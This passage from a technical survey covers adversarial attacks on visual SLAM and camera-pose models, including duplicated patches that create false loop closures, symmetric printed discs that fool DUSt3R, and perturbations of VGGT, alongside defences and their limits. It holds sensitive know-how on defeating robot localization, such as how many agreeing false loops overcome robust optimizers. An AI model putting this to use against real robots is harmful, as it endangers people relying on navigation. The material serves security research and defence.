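Perceptual aliasing occurs when different places look similar to the software. Lajoie, Hu and colleagues count it among the main causes of SLAM failure outside the laboratory in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models* (2018). Ikram, Khaliq and colleagues used it as an attack in *Perceptual Aliasing++* (2022). According to Kim, Urschler and colleagues in *Attacking the Loop* (2023), Ikram's team placed a simple, highly textured patch at different spots in a physical scene, which disrupted the feature matching that loop detection relies on.

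Identical patches help a false loop past both checks. A common similarity score for two word tallies is

$$s=1-\tfrac12\sum_w\left|a_w-b_w\right|,$$

where $a_w$ and $b_w$ are the shares of word $w$ in the two images. If the patch supplies a fraction $f$ of each tally and the images have nothing else in common, the score is exactly $f$. Most systems give rare words more weight, so an unusual pattern counts for more than its share of the features.

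The geometric check then finds correct feature matches because the two patches have the same pattern. If they are also the same size, a single camera motion explains all the matches. Chen and colleagues' repetitive posters corrupted matching between consecutive images, whereas here good matching makes the false loop more convincing. The distance between the patches determines the size of the error. A camera five metres from the second patch appears to be five metres from the first, so if the patches are 80 metres apart, the false constraint implies a shift of 80 metres.

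The clearest physical example comes from a test of a defence in *Towards Accurate Loop Closure Detection in Semantic SLAM* (2023), in which a person carried a stereo camera through two adjacent offices with the same posters on the walls. ORB-SLAM2 and ORB-SLAM3 both closed a false loop, and their trajectories became so distorted that they cut through walls. The posters were meant to make the offices look similar and were not optimized against either program. The test had no comparison run without the posters, so it doesn't isolate their effect, and the offices may have looked alike anyway.

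The proposed defence avoided the false loop by also comparing the objects around each place and their arrangement. Two offices with the same posters can still have different desks and chairs. This check makes the attack harder, but an attacker who can duplicate posters may also be able to duplicate furniture.

### Thirty-four matches on a KITTI recording

In their 2022 survey of sensor attacks, Xu and colleagues caused a false loop in ORB-SLAM2 while it ran with default settings on a KITTI recording of a mid-sized city. They chose a T-junction and a straight road, which look different to a person. They copied objects from the road scene into the junction scene and added patches to both, choosing small items with many detectable corners and preserving their relative size and position.

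The software then found 34 pairs of matching features between the two keyframes, enough to pass its checks. When the car reached the junction, ORB-SLAM2 placed it on the straight road.

ORB-SLAM extracts about 2,000 features from a KITTI image, so the 34 matches involved less than 2% of them. To shift the pose during tracking, an attacker must control most of the matched features. A false loop requires far fewer, because two unrelated places produce few other matches that could contradict it. The remaining features at the junction had no match on the straight road, but the software ignores missing matches. A check that counted the features that should have matched but didn't would have flagged the loop as suspicious.

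The number 34 is not a general threshold. For SLAMTricker (2025), Xu and colleagues looked for pairs of places that had more than 40 matches before any alteration.

The 2022 demonstration is a single example on edited recordings. Xu and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and say that physical experiments would be more convincing. They report no trajectory error or success rate, so the example shows that a false loop is possible but not how often an attacker could cause one.

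### Changing the input to a loop classifier

Kim and colleagues attacked SymbioLCD2, a loop detector that turns each image into a graph. The graph's nodes are recognized objects and visual features, and its connections record the distances between them. A classifier compares the graphs to find loop candidates. The attacker intercepts each graph before it reaches the classifier, adds or removes a few connections, and observes the output. This is a black-box attack on the classifier, but it requires access to the program's intermediate data.

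The attack can change at most $rn^2$ connections in a graph with $n$ nodes. At the largest budget, $r=0.0003$, this allows three changes in a graph of 100 nodes. The attack chooses which connections to change by ranking nodes by eigencentrality, a measure that gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores. The table shows the decline in detection accuracy, in percent, on a TUM recording of a desk, averaged over ten runs.

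| Changes allowed per 100 nodes | Random walk | Shortest path | Eigencentrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 11.2 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 24.3 | 27.9 |

Over five recordings, the largest budget reduced accuracy by an average of 26.5% with eigencentrality and 16.5% with the random walk. Careful selection therefore helps the attacker, but changes chosen largely by chance do more than 60% as much damage, so the classifier seems fragile even to unsophisticated attacks.

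Kim and colleagues measured classification accuracy, not trajectory error. A classifier error can create a false loop, which distorts the trajectory, or miss a real one, which leaves existing drift in place. A geometric check after the classifier might reject many false candidates. Kim and colleagues consider graph changes a greater threat than patches because people nearby could notice a patch, but an attacker with enough software access to change the graph could probably alter the pose directly.

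### Deciding which constraints to distrust

Defences against false loops work either before a constraint enters the pose graph or during the optimization. *AEROS* (2021) argues for the second approach because checks made beforehand need tuning for each application and sensor. One such check builds a temporary graph of the candidate loops and uses a chi-squared test to determine whether the remaining errors are larger than the stated uncertainties allow.

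ORB-SLAM's pose graph has a mild form of protection called a Huber loss. Beyond a limit of $k$ standard deviations, a larger contradiction no longer pulls harder. Let $\sigma_d$ be the drift the software expects over the route and $\sigma_l$ the standard deviation of the loop. A false loop then moves the end of the route by at most

$$a=\frac{k\,\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_l}.$$

With $k=2.5$, the error at pose 4 in the corridor falls from 2.25 to 0.75 metres. On a kilometre route with an expected drift of 3.2 metres, the limit is 256 metres, which gives almost no protection. *GSLAM* (2017) reports a test on two scenes where repetitive structures had caused false loops. The Huber loss and a method based on expectation maximization both failed to exclude the false loops, but a method that minimizes absolute instead of squared errors identified them. *GSLAM* suggests that the two methods failed because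 they estimated rotation, scale and translation together. Another possible reason for the Huber loss's failure is that, under the formula, a false loop never stops influencing the estimate.

**Switchable constraints**, which Niko Sünderhauf and Peter Protzel introduced in 2012, let the optimizer turn a loop off. Each loop gets a switch $s$ between 0 and 1, and turning it off incurs a penalty $\Phi$. For a loop whose error is $r$ standard deviations, the optimizer minimizes

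$$s^2r^2+\Phi(1-s)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s=\frac{\Phi}{\Phi+r^2}.$$

The false loop in the corridor differs from the odometry by 30 standard deviations. With $\Phi=1$, its switch falls to about 0.001, and the trajectory moves by less than a tenth of a millimetre. But if the optimizer starts from a trajectory that the false loop has already bent, $r$ is small and the switch may stay on.

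Graduated non-convexity reduces this dependence. The optimizer first solves an easier version of the problem in which every loop has nearly full weight. It then lowers the weights of loops with large errors and solves again, applying a stricter rule each round. In the corridor, the false loop starts with an error of 7.5 standard deviations. By the time its weight has fallen to 0.1, the trajectory has moved back towards the odometry and its error has grown to 23 standard deviations, so the next round lowers the weight further.

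This works because the optimizer treats the odometry as sound. In the first solution, the three steps and the false loop each have an error of 7.5 standard deviations, so one cannot tell from the errors alone that the loop is the wrong measurement.

**Pairwise consistency maximization** compares the loops with one another. Joshua Mangelson and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for merging maps from several robots. If one loop links pose $i$ to pose $j$ and another links $k$ to $l$, the software follows the first loop from $i$ to $j$, the odometry from $j$ to $l$, the second loop backwards to $k$, and the odometry back to $i$. If both loops are correct, this path should end close to where it began. The software tests every pair and keeps the largest set of loops in which every pair passes. When the two loops are close together, the test uses only short stretches of odometry, so drift over the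 whole route has little influence.

### When several false loops agree

A camera that passes a duplicated patch usually records it in several keyframes. Each keyframe can produce a false loop, and these loops all imply the same displacement. Lajoie and colleagues stress that perceptual aliasing produces many wrong constraints that are consistent with one another.

For switchable constraints, $m$ agreeing loops win when accepting them costs less than switching them all off. If they demand a displacement $D$, that happens roughly when

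$$\frac{D^2}{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_l^2/m}<m\,\Phi .$$

In the corridor, with $\Phi=1$, it would take about 300 false loops to move the trajectory, because the software expects little drift in three metres of travel and the odometry is therefore strong evidence against the loops. On the kilometre route, where the expected drift is 3.2 metres, ten false loops that agree with each other can move the trajectory 10 metres. A single loop can move it 3 metres, since a shift of that size looks like an ordinary correction.

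Graduated non-convexity commonly ends with the same cost function as switchable constraints, so the same calculation applies. Searching better for the minimum of that function doesn't help when the false trajectory has the lowest cost. Pairwise consistency maximization instead keeps the largest set of loops that agree with one another, so it keeps twelve false loops that agree rather than eight true ones.

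Lajoie and colleagues address the problem by modelling the correlation between wrong loops, and their optimization doesn't require an initial guess. If ten loops come from the same patch, the software should treat them as one piece of evidence. But true loops also come in groups, for example when a car drives along a street for the second time, and a model that discounts every group would weaken those too.

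More recent systems add a separate check on candidate loops. *ViSTA-SLAM* (2025) passes each candidate pair to a neural network that estimates the relative pose and a confidence, and discards pairs with low confidence. This made its results much more stable when visual-word counts had produced false loops. *ROVER* (2025) checks a loop against the robot's earlier trajectory instead of using appearance. Duplicated patches can't directly defeat that check, but a trajectory already distorted by an attack could. Both systems address naturally similar places, so their results don't establish how well they would withstand patches designed to pass their checks.

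Xu and colleagues' false loop at the junction worked against ORB-SLAM2's default optimizer, and the office posters were tested against two programs from the same family. Neither result shows whether a robust optimizer would have rejected the loop.

### Preventing a true closure

An attacker can also leave drift uncorrected by stopping the software from recognizing a place it has visited. In the 2022 survey, Xu and colleagues considered this easy to do by adding enough visual noise to a critical part of the scene, but they didn't test it. By 2025 they considered it hard, because the software tries again with every new keyframe.

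If an attack reduces the chance of recognizing a place to 10% per keyframe, and the chances are independent, the probability of missing the place in all 20 keyframes of an overlap is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. The attacker therefore has to disrupt most of the stretch where the route overlaps itself. This is much easier when the overlap is short, such as a single crossing.

Experimenters also need a baseline measured without the attack. In *Why ORB-SLAM is missing commonly occurring loop closures?*, Khaliq et al. (2023) found that ORB-SLAM misses common loops with no attacker present, and that a bias in KITTI had hidden these failures. They published indoor recordings with difficult loops, which would make a better test than KITTI alone.

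The damage from a missed closure is limited to the drift it would have removed, which was about 40 metres on KITTI 09. An attacker who has already caused drift by other means gains more from a missed closure, and a robust optimizer can help the attacker by rejecting true loops. Suppose an attack has displaced the estimate by 10 metres when a robot returns to its starting point, but the software expects a drift of only 0.3 metres. The true loop now differs from the odometry by more than 30 times the expected drift, so switchable constraints would disable it. Several consistent true loops could override the odometry, but at $\Phi=1$ it would take about a thousand of them. Pairwise consistency maximization works better here because the true loops are still consistent with one another, provided the software doesn't also test them against the corrupted odometry.

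## Patterns that confuse learned matching and camera-pose models

Identical marks defeat ORB's hand-designed descriptors. Two possible remedies are to learn the features from data or to have a network estimate the geometry directly. Learned systems are still vulnerable, since pixel noise can break GCN-SLAM and a patterned board can mislead TartanVO in simulation. Two further studies show that repeated texture can also confuse learned systems. In both, repeated patterns that nobody had optimized caused much of the disruption.

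### Two regions that imitate each other

SuperPoint is a neural network that replaces both the corner detector and the descriptor. It divides the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and outputs either a feature position or "no feature" for each cell. It also describes each region with 256 numbers.

Pao, Lai and Lin (2024), in *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, tried to make SuperPoint's features match between two different places. They put two patterned regions, A and B, in the same flat scene. The attack succeeds if the software matches A in the first image to B in the second. Two plain copies of a pattern wouldn't look quite alike, because a flat surface changes shape in the image when the camera moves. If the homography $H$ maps the first view to the second, the team gives B the shape $H^{-1}A$ and shifts it to one side. The change of viewpoint then cancels the distortion,

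$$H\left(H^{-1}A\right)=A,$$

so B looks in the second image much as A looked in the first. The false matches can then all support the same wrong motion.

The team filled the regions with a chessboard or with patterns computed from SuperPoint's gradients. One gradient pattern makes the network more likely to find a feature anywhere in a cell, and another makes it favour one position. The team digitally inserted the patterns into 59 scenes from HPatches, a collection of photographs, each with a reference image and five views from other viewpoints. They then matched the features, estimated the homography with RANSAC, and checked where it placed the four corners of the image. Without any pattern, 51% of the corners landed within three pixels of the right place.

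| Pattern | Regions 64 pixels wide | 128 pixels | 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 50% | 39% | 13% |
| Gradient, one position | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Gradient, any position | 53% | 48% | 46% |
| Chessboard, then optimized | not tested | 33% | not tested |

The plain chessboard did more harm than either gradient pattern, and optimizing it made it even more harmful. Pao and colleagues point out that SuperPoint is sensitive to chessboards because its early training uses similar synthetic images.

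The number of false matches doesn't explain the difference. At 256 pixels, the one-position pattern had a false match rate of 73% and the chessboard 71%, and the two contained similar shares of the image's features. But the one-position pattern left accuracy unchanged, while the chessboard cut it to a quarter. The chessboard's false matches may have agreed with one another while the one-position pattern's were scattered, in which case RANSAC would have removed only the scattered ones. The team did not measure this. The comparison does rule out the explanation that the regions do harm just by covering real texture.

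SIFT, an older hand-designed method, lost less accuracy to the same patterns, falling from 59% to 54% with the chessboard and to 55% with the optimized version. Learning the features therefore seems to have added a weakness to this kind of pattern. ORB's corner detector is probably even less sensitive to a plain chessboard than SIFT, because it requires an unbroken arc of brighter or darker pixels and the brightness around a chessboard junction alternates. That would explain why Ebine and colleagues' checkerboard video failed against ORB-SLAM3.

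The attack depends on scale. The chessboard no longer reduced accuracy when it was half or twice the size of the region it had to fill. A robot driving towards a patch would see it grow across that range. The exact viewpoint mattered less. The chessboard still lowered accuracy to 42% when the team fitted the regions to one view and left them in place for the others.

### A disc that looks the same from twelve sides

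DUSt3R has no separate matching step. The network takes two photographs and predicts a 3D position for every pixel, in the first camera's coordinates. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) credits it with introducing this approach for arbitrary image pairs without prior camera calibration. Software derives the camera poses from the predicted positions and, for more than two images, aligns the results from many pairs.

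Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*, attacked DUSt3R with a printed disc underneath the object in the photographs. The disc consists of 12 identical segments, like slices of a pizza, so turning it by 30° leaves it unchanged. If a camera circles the disc by an angle $\psi$, the disc looks as it would after a move of

$$\psi'=\psi-30^\circ k$$

for any whole number $k$. In the physical tests, five cameras stood evenly around the disc, about 72° apart. Since 72 is twice 30 plus 12, neighbouring cameras saw the disc as if they were only 12° apart. Only the object and the room around the disc reveal the true angle.

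Ding and colleagues then optimized the texture of the segments to make all the cameras appear to face the same way. Ideally, the attacker would compare the three axes of one camera with those of another and maximize their similarity. DUSt3R doesn't output these axes, and the alignment that recovers them runs in many steps, which makes gradients hard to trace. The team therefore uses the predicted positions. Across the image of the disc, each of the three coordinates increases in some direction. Let $\tau_i^a$ and $\tau_i^b$ be the directions for coordinate $i$ in images $a$ and $b$. The attack maximizes

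$$L_{\mathrm{poc}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{\tau_i^a\cdot\tau_i^b}{\|\tau_i^a\|\,\|\tau_i^b\|}.$$

Both sets of positions use the first camera's coordinates, so these directions agree unless the camera has circled the disc. The loss constrains only the angle around the disc, not the camera's height or distance. DUSt3R still placed the five cameras at nearly the same spot in the physical tests.

### Printed discs and six pose models

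The team photographed 24 objects on discs with a radius of 15 or 20 centimetres, taking five groups of five images per object. They had optimized the pattern only against DUSt3R and tested five other models without using their weights. The table gives the share of camera pairs whose estimated relative rotation was within 15° of the true value. The last column measures how similar the estimated rotations were to one another with the optimized disc, where 1 means identical orientations. With the ordinary disc, this value was 0.62 for all six models.

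| Model | Ordinary tabletop texture | Same texture in 12 segments | Optimized segments | Similarity, optimized disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.94 |
| MASt3R | 99% | 45% | 6% | 0.86 |
| Ray Diffusion | 79% | 29% | 6% | 0.69 |
| Ray Regression | 79% | 27% | 10% | 0.66 |
| RelPose++ | 57% | 30% | 20% | 0.66 |
| PoseDiffusion | 64% | 19% | 14% | 0.65 |

This is strong physical evidence because real cameras photographed the pattern on paper, and an ordinary disc of the same size served as the control. The attack also transferred to every other model, but the estimated orientations collapsed towards a single direction only in DUSt3R and MASt3R, which extends DUSt3R with dense matching. In the other four models, the similarity stayed close to 0.62, so most of their errors probably pointed in different directions.

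### How much the symmetry does by itself

Ding and colleagues tested the effects of symmetry and optimization, separately and together, in 1,000 rendered scenes with five views each. With the ordinary tabletop texture, DUSt3R estimated 97% of the rotations to within 15°. Cutting the same texture into 12 repeated segments reduced this to 46%, and optimizing the segments reduced it to 22%. A disc optimized without the segment structure reduced it only to 59%, so the repeated segments alone did more harm than optimization without them, although that disc developed a rough six-fold symmetry during optimization.

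The supplement to *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) repeats the comparison with ten everyday textures, including gravel, grass, fabric and tiles. In their normal form, they gave between 82% and 99%. A square-tiled wall and fabric with vertical stripes were among the worst, but both had far less effect than a radial pattern. When the textures were arranged as repeated segments, they gave between 31% and 70%. The most harmful, a grey ceramic tile texture, left DUSt3R with a combined score for rotation and direction of travel of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the optimized disc. An attacker without access to any model could therefore come close to the optimized result.

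The optimized disc was less effective in the rendered scenes than in print, partly because the rendered views came from random angles. About 6 to 8% of random camera pairs differ by less than 15°, so a model that always estimates no rotation still gets those pairs right. The real cameras always differed by at least 15°.

The supplement also tests COLMAP, a standard program for reconstructing scenes from photographs, with SuperPoint features and a learned matcher called SuperGlue. With the ordinary disc, COLMAP found poses for only 58.5% of the images, and nearly all were wrong because five views are too few for this method. With the repeated segments, it found poses for 98.7%, and these were wrong too. The test shows that the repeated pattern led COLMAP to accept wrong poses where it would otherwise have produced none, but accuracy was already too low for the test to show that the pattern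 made the poses worse.

### Why these results don't carry over directly to odometry

Neither study measured a trajectory. Pao and colleagues compared pairs of flat images, and Ding and colleagues used a few widely spaced views of one object. A robot's camera takes many images in quick succession, so it usually moves only slightly between them. If the camera circles a 12-segment disc by 1° between frames, the images fit a move of 1°, 31° or −29°, and the smallest is correct. At ten images a second, the robot would have to circle the disc at 300° per second to move a full segment between frames. A system that assumes steady motion should easily pick the correct move.

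The disc could matter more when a system compares images taken from different sides, as when closing a loop or recovering from tracking loss. Suppose a robot returns to the disc from a direction 60° away from its first approach. The disc looks the same, so a false constraint could turn the estimated heading by 60°, which would add ten metres of position error over the next ten metres of travel. Nobody appears to have tested this. The disc would also have to dominate the view, since Ding and colleagues found small patches largely ineffective against pose models, which rely on the texture of each image region separately.

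A failure in one component also doesn't always affect the estimated trajectory. Hefny and colleagues compressed video from a small drone to 0.3 megabits per second. In a separate tracking test, ORB matching failed completely, while SuperPoint features lasted about 16 frames, almost as long as on clean video. But with a stereo camera, ORB-SLAM3's absolute trajectory error rose only from 7.2 to 7.8 centimetres on the compressed recording. A patch that ruins matching between two images might likewise have little effect on a system that keeps a map.

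### VGGT and the SLAM systems built on it

VGGT extends DUSt3R's approach to many images at once, estimating camera poses, depth and scene points in a single pass. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, attacked it by adding noise to the images. With access to VGGT's weights, they trained a second network to generate different noise for each view. This network takes 50 to 500 milliseconds per scene, whereas optimizing the noise separately for each scene takes 25 to 200 seconds.

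The team measured damage as the distance between the points reconstructed before and after the attack. With eight views of everyday objects, the distance was 2.01 for the trained network and 1.96 for noise optimized over 20 steps, about three times the 0.67 for both random noise and a universal perturbation. The paper's image-quality figure implies a typical change of about eight brightness levels out of 255, twice the limit in the main attacks on SC-Depth, although the paper describes the perturbations as imperceptible.

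These numbers are weak evidence about the pose. The attack's loss pulls every scene point towards the origin, and if the whole scene and the camera's path shrank together, adjusting the scale during alignment would remove the error. Song and colleagues report that the camera poses also degraded, since all of VGGT's outputs share one backbone, but they show this only in a plot for sets of eight views.

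Other recent attacks are further from odometry. *PatchPoison* (2026) inserts a small checkerboard into a set of photographs to corrupt the camera poses that standard reconstruction software estimates from them. It mentions DUSt3R and MASt3R only as possible future targets. *AdvSplat* (2026) attacks networks that turn a few photographs into a scene for rendering new views.

A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no targeted attack with trajectory results on DROID-SLAM, MASt3R-SLAM, VGGT-SLAM or the learned odometry program DPVO. It is therefore unknown whether an attacker could make these systems drift, and the lack of published attacks is not evidence that they are safe.

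The closest available measurements are of ordinary faults. In Hefny and colleagues' tests, a severe simulated lens crack raised MASt3R-SLAM's ATE from 1.7 to 8.8 centimetres on an indoor recording, about half of ORB-SLAM3's error with the same crack. On the drone recording, VGGT-SLAM's error rose from 17.6 to 20.9 centimetres with heavy compression and to 19.4 centimetres with half the frames missing. ORB-SLAM3's error rose to only 9.9 centimetres with the missing frames, which was still lower than VGGT-SLAM's on clean video, but ORB-SLAM3 used two cameras and VGGT-SLAM used one.

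An attack on such a system might be hard to notice from the model's output. VGGT and similar models give a confidence value for the geometry at each pixel but no uncertainty for the camera pose (*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, 2026). A SLAM program that receives a wrong pose from one of these models therefore has no uncertainty estimate it can use to give that pose less weight.

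## Detecting and discarding hostile image content

Without a second sensor, a system has to find hostile content in the same images it uses to estimate motion. Outlier rejection discards features that are inconsistent with the majority, so it doesn't help once most features are hostile. Other camera-only defences look for unusual texture or moving objects, or limit how much any one part of the image can affect the estimate.

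A defence can look strong only because the attacker didn't know about it. *Detection Defenses* (2023), a study of patch attacks on optical flow, describes two earlier defences for which this was true. Both contained steps without a usable gradient, which hindered the attacker's optimization, and both failed when attackers replaced those steps with differentiable ones. The table shows where researchers have tested each kind of defence and whether the attacker could adapt.

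| Defence | Tests under attack | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Texture detector with reweighting | Five SLAM and odometry programs | No |
| Random choice of features or matches | None | – |
| Detector that changes the robot's speed | Place recognition, with simulated detectors | No |
| Filtering the image | Optical flow and robot-control models | Yes, for optical flow |
| Masking moving objects | DynaSLAM, in two attack studies | Not reported |
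| Spreading features over the image | ORB-SLAM, in several attack studies | Yes, in SLAMTricker |
| Adversarial training | Robot-control models | Not reported |
| Certified bounds | Classifiers and keypoint detectors | Bounds cover every attack within their limits |

### A detector for unusual texture

Chen and colleagues designed a defence against their own posters, which have denser fine texture than the surfaces around them. The software first converts each frame into a texture map with a method called the Weber Local Descriptor. For a pixel of brightness $x_c$ with neighbours $x_i$, it computes

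$$\xi=\arctan\left(\sum_i\frac{x_i-x_c}{x_c}\right).$$

On a plain surface the result is zero. If all eight neighbours are ten levels brighter than the central pixel, the result is 39° for a central pixel of brightness 100 and 76° for one of brightness 20, so faint texture on a dark surface also stands out. The software also computes the direction of the brightness change. To save time, it concentrates on places where a poster is likely, such as roadsides and buildings.

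The texture map then goes to a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. It rebuilds textures badly if they are unlike those it was trained on, so a large difference between input and output indicates a possible attack.

After an alarm, the system switches to a robust mode that changes how much each feature counts. Let $e_{ij}$ be the distance in pixels between the projection of map point $j$ into frame $i$ and its matched feature. The system minimizes

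$$\sum_{i,j}s_j^2\log\left(1+\frac{e_{ij}^2}{s_j^2}\right),$$

where $s_j$ is the point's reliability divided by a constant that the defender sets. A match with no error has full weight, and a match with an error of $s_j$ pixels has half.

This weighting can produce the correct pose even when most features are hostile. Suppose again that 60 of 100 features slide by 5 pixels while the camera stands still. If every $s_j$ is 1, the correct pose has a loss of 195 and the false one 130, so the optimizer selects the false pose. If the 60 sliding features are clustered on a poster and get an $s_j$ of 0.5, while the others get 2, the correct pose has a loss of 69 and the false one 317.

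The paper's definition would have the opposite effect, because it makes reliability rise with the density of surrounding features. But Chen and colleagues write that the method should favour features from sparser regions, so the definition is probably a slip. Even the intended version can fail where good features are crowded together, for example around a doorway in a white corridor. If the 60 good features are on the doorway and the 40 sliding ones are spread out, the method favours the false pose, and the attacker no longer needs a majority.

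### Detection rate and remaining error

Chen and colleagues tested the detector in 100 real driving scenarios. It flagged 36 of the 38 attacks and raised no false alarms in the 62 scenarios without an attack. They report correct alarms for "all 36 potential threats", which leaves out the two misses. The scenarios included ordinary billboards and pedestrians, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether any included fences, brickwork or rows of windows, which are more likely to resemble the hidden pattern. No false alarms in 62 scenarios is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

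The next table gives ORB-SLAM3's error in metres. The first five rows cover edited recordings and the last four cover physical tests. The values without an attack for the physical tests come from the main experiments, which the team ran separately.

| Place | No attack | Attack | Attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI 07 | 3.37 | 14.50 | 4.15 |
| RobotCar | 8.11 | 15.24 | 8.59 |
| 4Seasons, countryside | 3.22 | 11.59 | 3.67 |
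| Complex Urban | 9.30 | 31.05 | 12.89 |
| 4Seasons, garage | 1.60 | 8.37 | 2.02 |
| City centre, car | 9.92 | 17.37 | 10.24 |
| Parking garage, car | 7.55 | 13.30 | 7.02 |
| Corridor, robot | 1.52 | 7.64 | 4.77 |
| Library, robot | 2.59 | 10.31 | 5.79 |

Across all five programs, the defence reduced the error by a median of 65% on the recordings and 41% in the physical tests, counting only cases where the attacked system kept tracking. No program lost tracking with the defence on. However, much of the error remained indoors, where an error of 4.77 metres still exceeds the width of the corridor.

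On the recordings, the defended error under attack was lower than the error without any attack in 10 of 25 cases. The robust mode may also correct ordinary errors, or the difference may come from variation between runs. Running the robust mode on unaltered recordings would help settle this, and would also show how a false alarm affects the error. The team didn't report such a test, because the system enters that mode only after an alarm.

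Chen and colleagues call the module lightweight but give no running time. At 30 frames a second, ORB-SLAM's tracking alone takes nearly all of the 33 milliseconds between frames, so the detector would have to run in parallel with it or on only some frames.

The attacker in these tests used the same kind of poster as before and made no attempt to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train posters to resemble ordinary texture more closely. They expect the defence to learn from new attacks, but they tested neither idea. Avoiding the detector might weaken the attack, since the posters rely on the dense texture that the detector looks for. The defence's value depends on how effective such posters would still be, and nobody has measured that.

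### Random choices in the matching

Xu and colleagues discuss two changes to the SLAM software that would make SLAMTricker's effect harder to predict, but they tested neither. The software could pick at random among the best candidate features for each map point, instead of always taking the closest match, or it could compute the pose from only a random selection of the matches. They also suggest adding other sensors.

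Random selection of matches would help only against an attacker who controls a bare majority of them. If 60 of 100 matches are hostile and the software draws 50 at random, the hostile ones still form a majority in about 97% of draws. Xu and colleagues' own robot tests suggest the same, since their pose-deviation attack depended on the share of map points under attack, not the number.

Using a random half of the matches could cause failures even without an attacker. Xu and colleagues warn that it makes relocalization more likely. In their motorway example, nine matches were too few to continue, and a random half of the original 16 would leave eight.

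Picking randomly among several candidate matches could help against repetitive posters. If every mismatch is off by one pattern spacing in the same direction, random picks would scatter the errors so that they partly cancel. This would probably fail against a moving surface, because the feature has really moved and the correct position may not be among the candidates. In a clean scene, the closest match is usually the right one, so random picks would add errors. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this loss of robustness.

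### A detector that changes how the robot drives

An alarm can also prompt the robot to change its behaviour. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) studied this for robots that locate themselves by place recognition. Such a robot finds the stored image whose neural-network descriptor is closest to that of its current image, and uses that stored image's position as its own.

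The attacks changed 10 to 50% of the values in the current image's descriptor by setting them to one constant, randomizing them, or copying them from an earlier image or from a stored image of a random place. Copying from stored images did the most harm, while constant and random values had little effect.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the current descriptor has a similarity of 0.8 to the right place and 0 to some wrong place. If the attacker replaces a fraction $f$ of its values with those of the wrong place, the similarities become about $0.8(1-f)$ and $f$. The wrong place becomes the better match once $f$ exceeds about 44%, which fits the sharp rise in error that Malone and colleagues found between 40 and 50%. Random values have almost no similarity to any stored image, so they weaken the right match without strengthening a wrong one.

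These attacks require access to the robot's software, because they alter the descriptor after the network has computed it. In a separate test, the team altered the images themselves with FGSM, using the gradients of the place-recognition network MixVPR. The share of images that MixVPR matched to within 3 metres of the right place fell from 86% to 25%. The same images lowered this share by 11 to 22 percentage points for three other networks.

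The driving experiment replayed recordings from an office and a campus. Malone and colleagues divided each route into zones and gave each a "safe" speed, fast or slow. The attacker altered 10% of the images at the safe speed and 70% at the other. The robot didn't know where the zones were or which speed was safe. After ten alarms, it tried each speed for ten images and continued at the one that produced fewer alarms. It could also reject position estimates from images that raised an alarm.

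The team simulated the detectors by generating alarms at random, with chosen rates for attacked and clean images. If the detector flags a share $T$ of attacked images and a share $F$ of clean ones, the alarm rates at the two speeds differ by

$$(0.7-0.1)(T-F).$$

Any detector with $T$ above $F$ therefore gives the robot some information about which speed is safer, and counting over ten images makes that information more reliable. The table's first and last columns come from the paper. The others follow from the set-up and leave out the time the robot spends trying speeds and the delay after it enters a new zone.

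| $T$ / $F$ | Expected alarms in 10 images, safe / unsafe speed | Chance of choosing the safe speed | Images attacked | Change in mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 5.0 / 5.0 | 50% | 40% | −5% to +4% |
| 60% / 40% | 4.2 / 5.4 | 70% | 28% | −20% to −30% |
| 75% / 25% | 3.0 / 6.0 | 91% | 15% | −42% to −60% |
| 85% / 15% | 2.2 / 6.4 | 98% | 11% | −51% to −69% |
| 95% / 5% | 1.4 / 6.8 | over 99% | 10% | −55% to −76% |

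A detector that misjudges one image in four roughly halves the mean error. In the office, for example, the error of one network, SALAD, fell from 0.60 to 0.25 metres. Most of the gain comes from choosing the right speed, and a better detector adds little once the robot usually chooses correctly.

The median error hardly changed, and the maximum stayed near 35 metres in the office and 81 metres on the campus with almost every detector. A single missed attack can still put the robot's estimated position at the far end of the route. A robot that acts on each estimate immediately needs another safeguard against such jumps.

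The benefit also depends on the detector making independent errors. A real detector that mistakes a brick wall for an attack would probably do so in all ten images of that wall, so counting alarms wouldn't average the error out. The attacker also didn't adapt. If it had attacked at the same rate at both speeds, the alarm rates would be equal and the robot would learn nothing from comparing them.

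Malone and colleagues didn't test odometry, where a rejected image costs more, because any error made while bridging the gap stays in the trajectory.

Ikram's team studied identical patches that create false loop closures. According to Malone and colleagues, the team proposed defending against these false place matches by giving each robot a database of sample attack images, so that it could reject loops based on those patterns. An attacker could get past this by using a new pattern.

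### Filtering the image

Blurring or compressing the image before the software uses it can remove fine pixel noise. The evidence about patches comes from other tasks. *Detect and Suppress* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and instructions, reports that JPEG compression and Gaussian blur give limited protection against patches. A large printed pattern survives mild blurring because it appears in the image as coarse shapes.

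Other filters try to find the patch and remove it. *Detection Defenses* tested two of these on optical-flow networks against attacks designed to evade them, and its full title calls such defences "an empty promise". The result is relevant to TartanVO, which computes motion from optical flow, but the paper didn't test the resulting trajectory.

Filtering can also destroy the features that odometry needs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran ORB-SLAM3 with a single camera on corrupted video, with no attacker involved. Its average error score rose from 0.014 on clean video to 0.173 with JPEG compression and 0.505 with Gaussian blur. The worst corruptions all scored exactly 1.000 with no spread, so the team probably counted a failed run as 1, and blur may have made about half the runs fail. A defender would use a milder filter. In Hefny and colleagues' stereo test, heavy video compression raised ORB-SLAM3's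 error by less than a centimetre, which suggests that the loss of accuracy depends strongly on the camera set-up.

### Masking and spreading features

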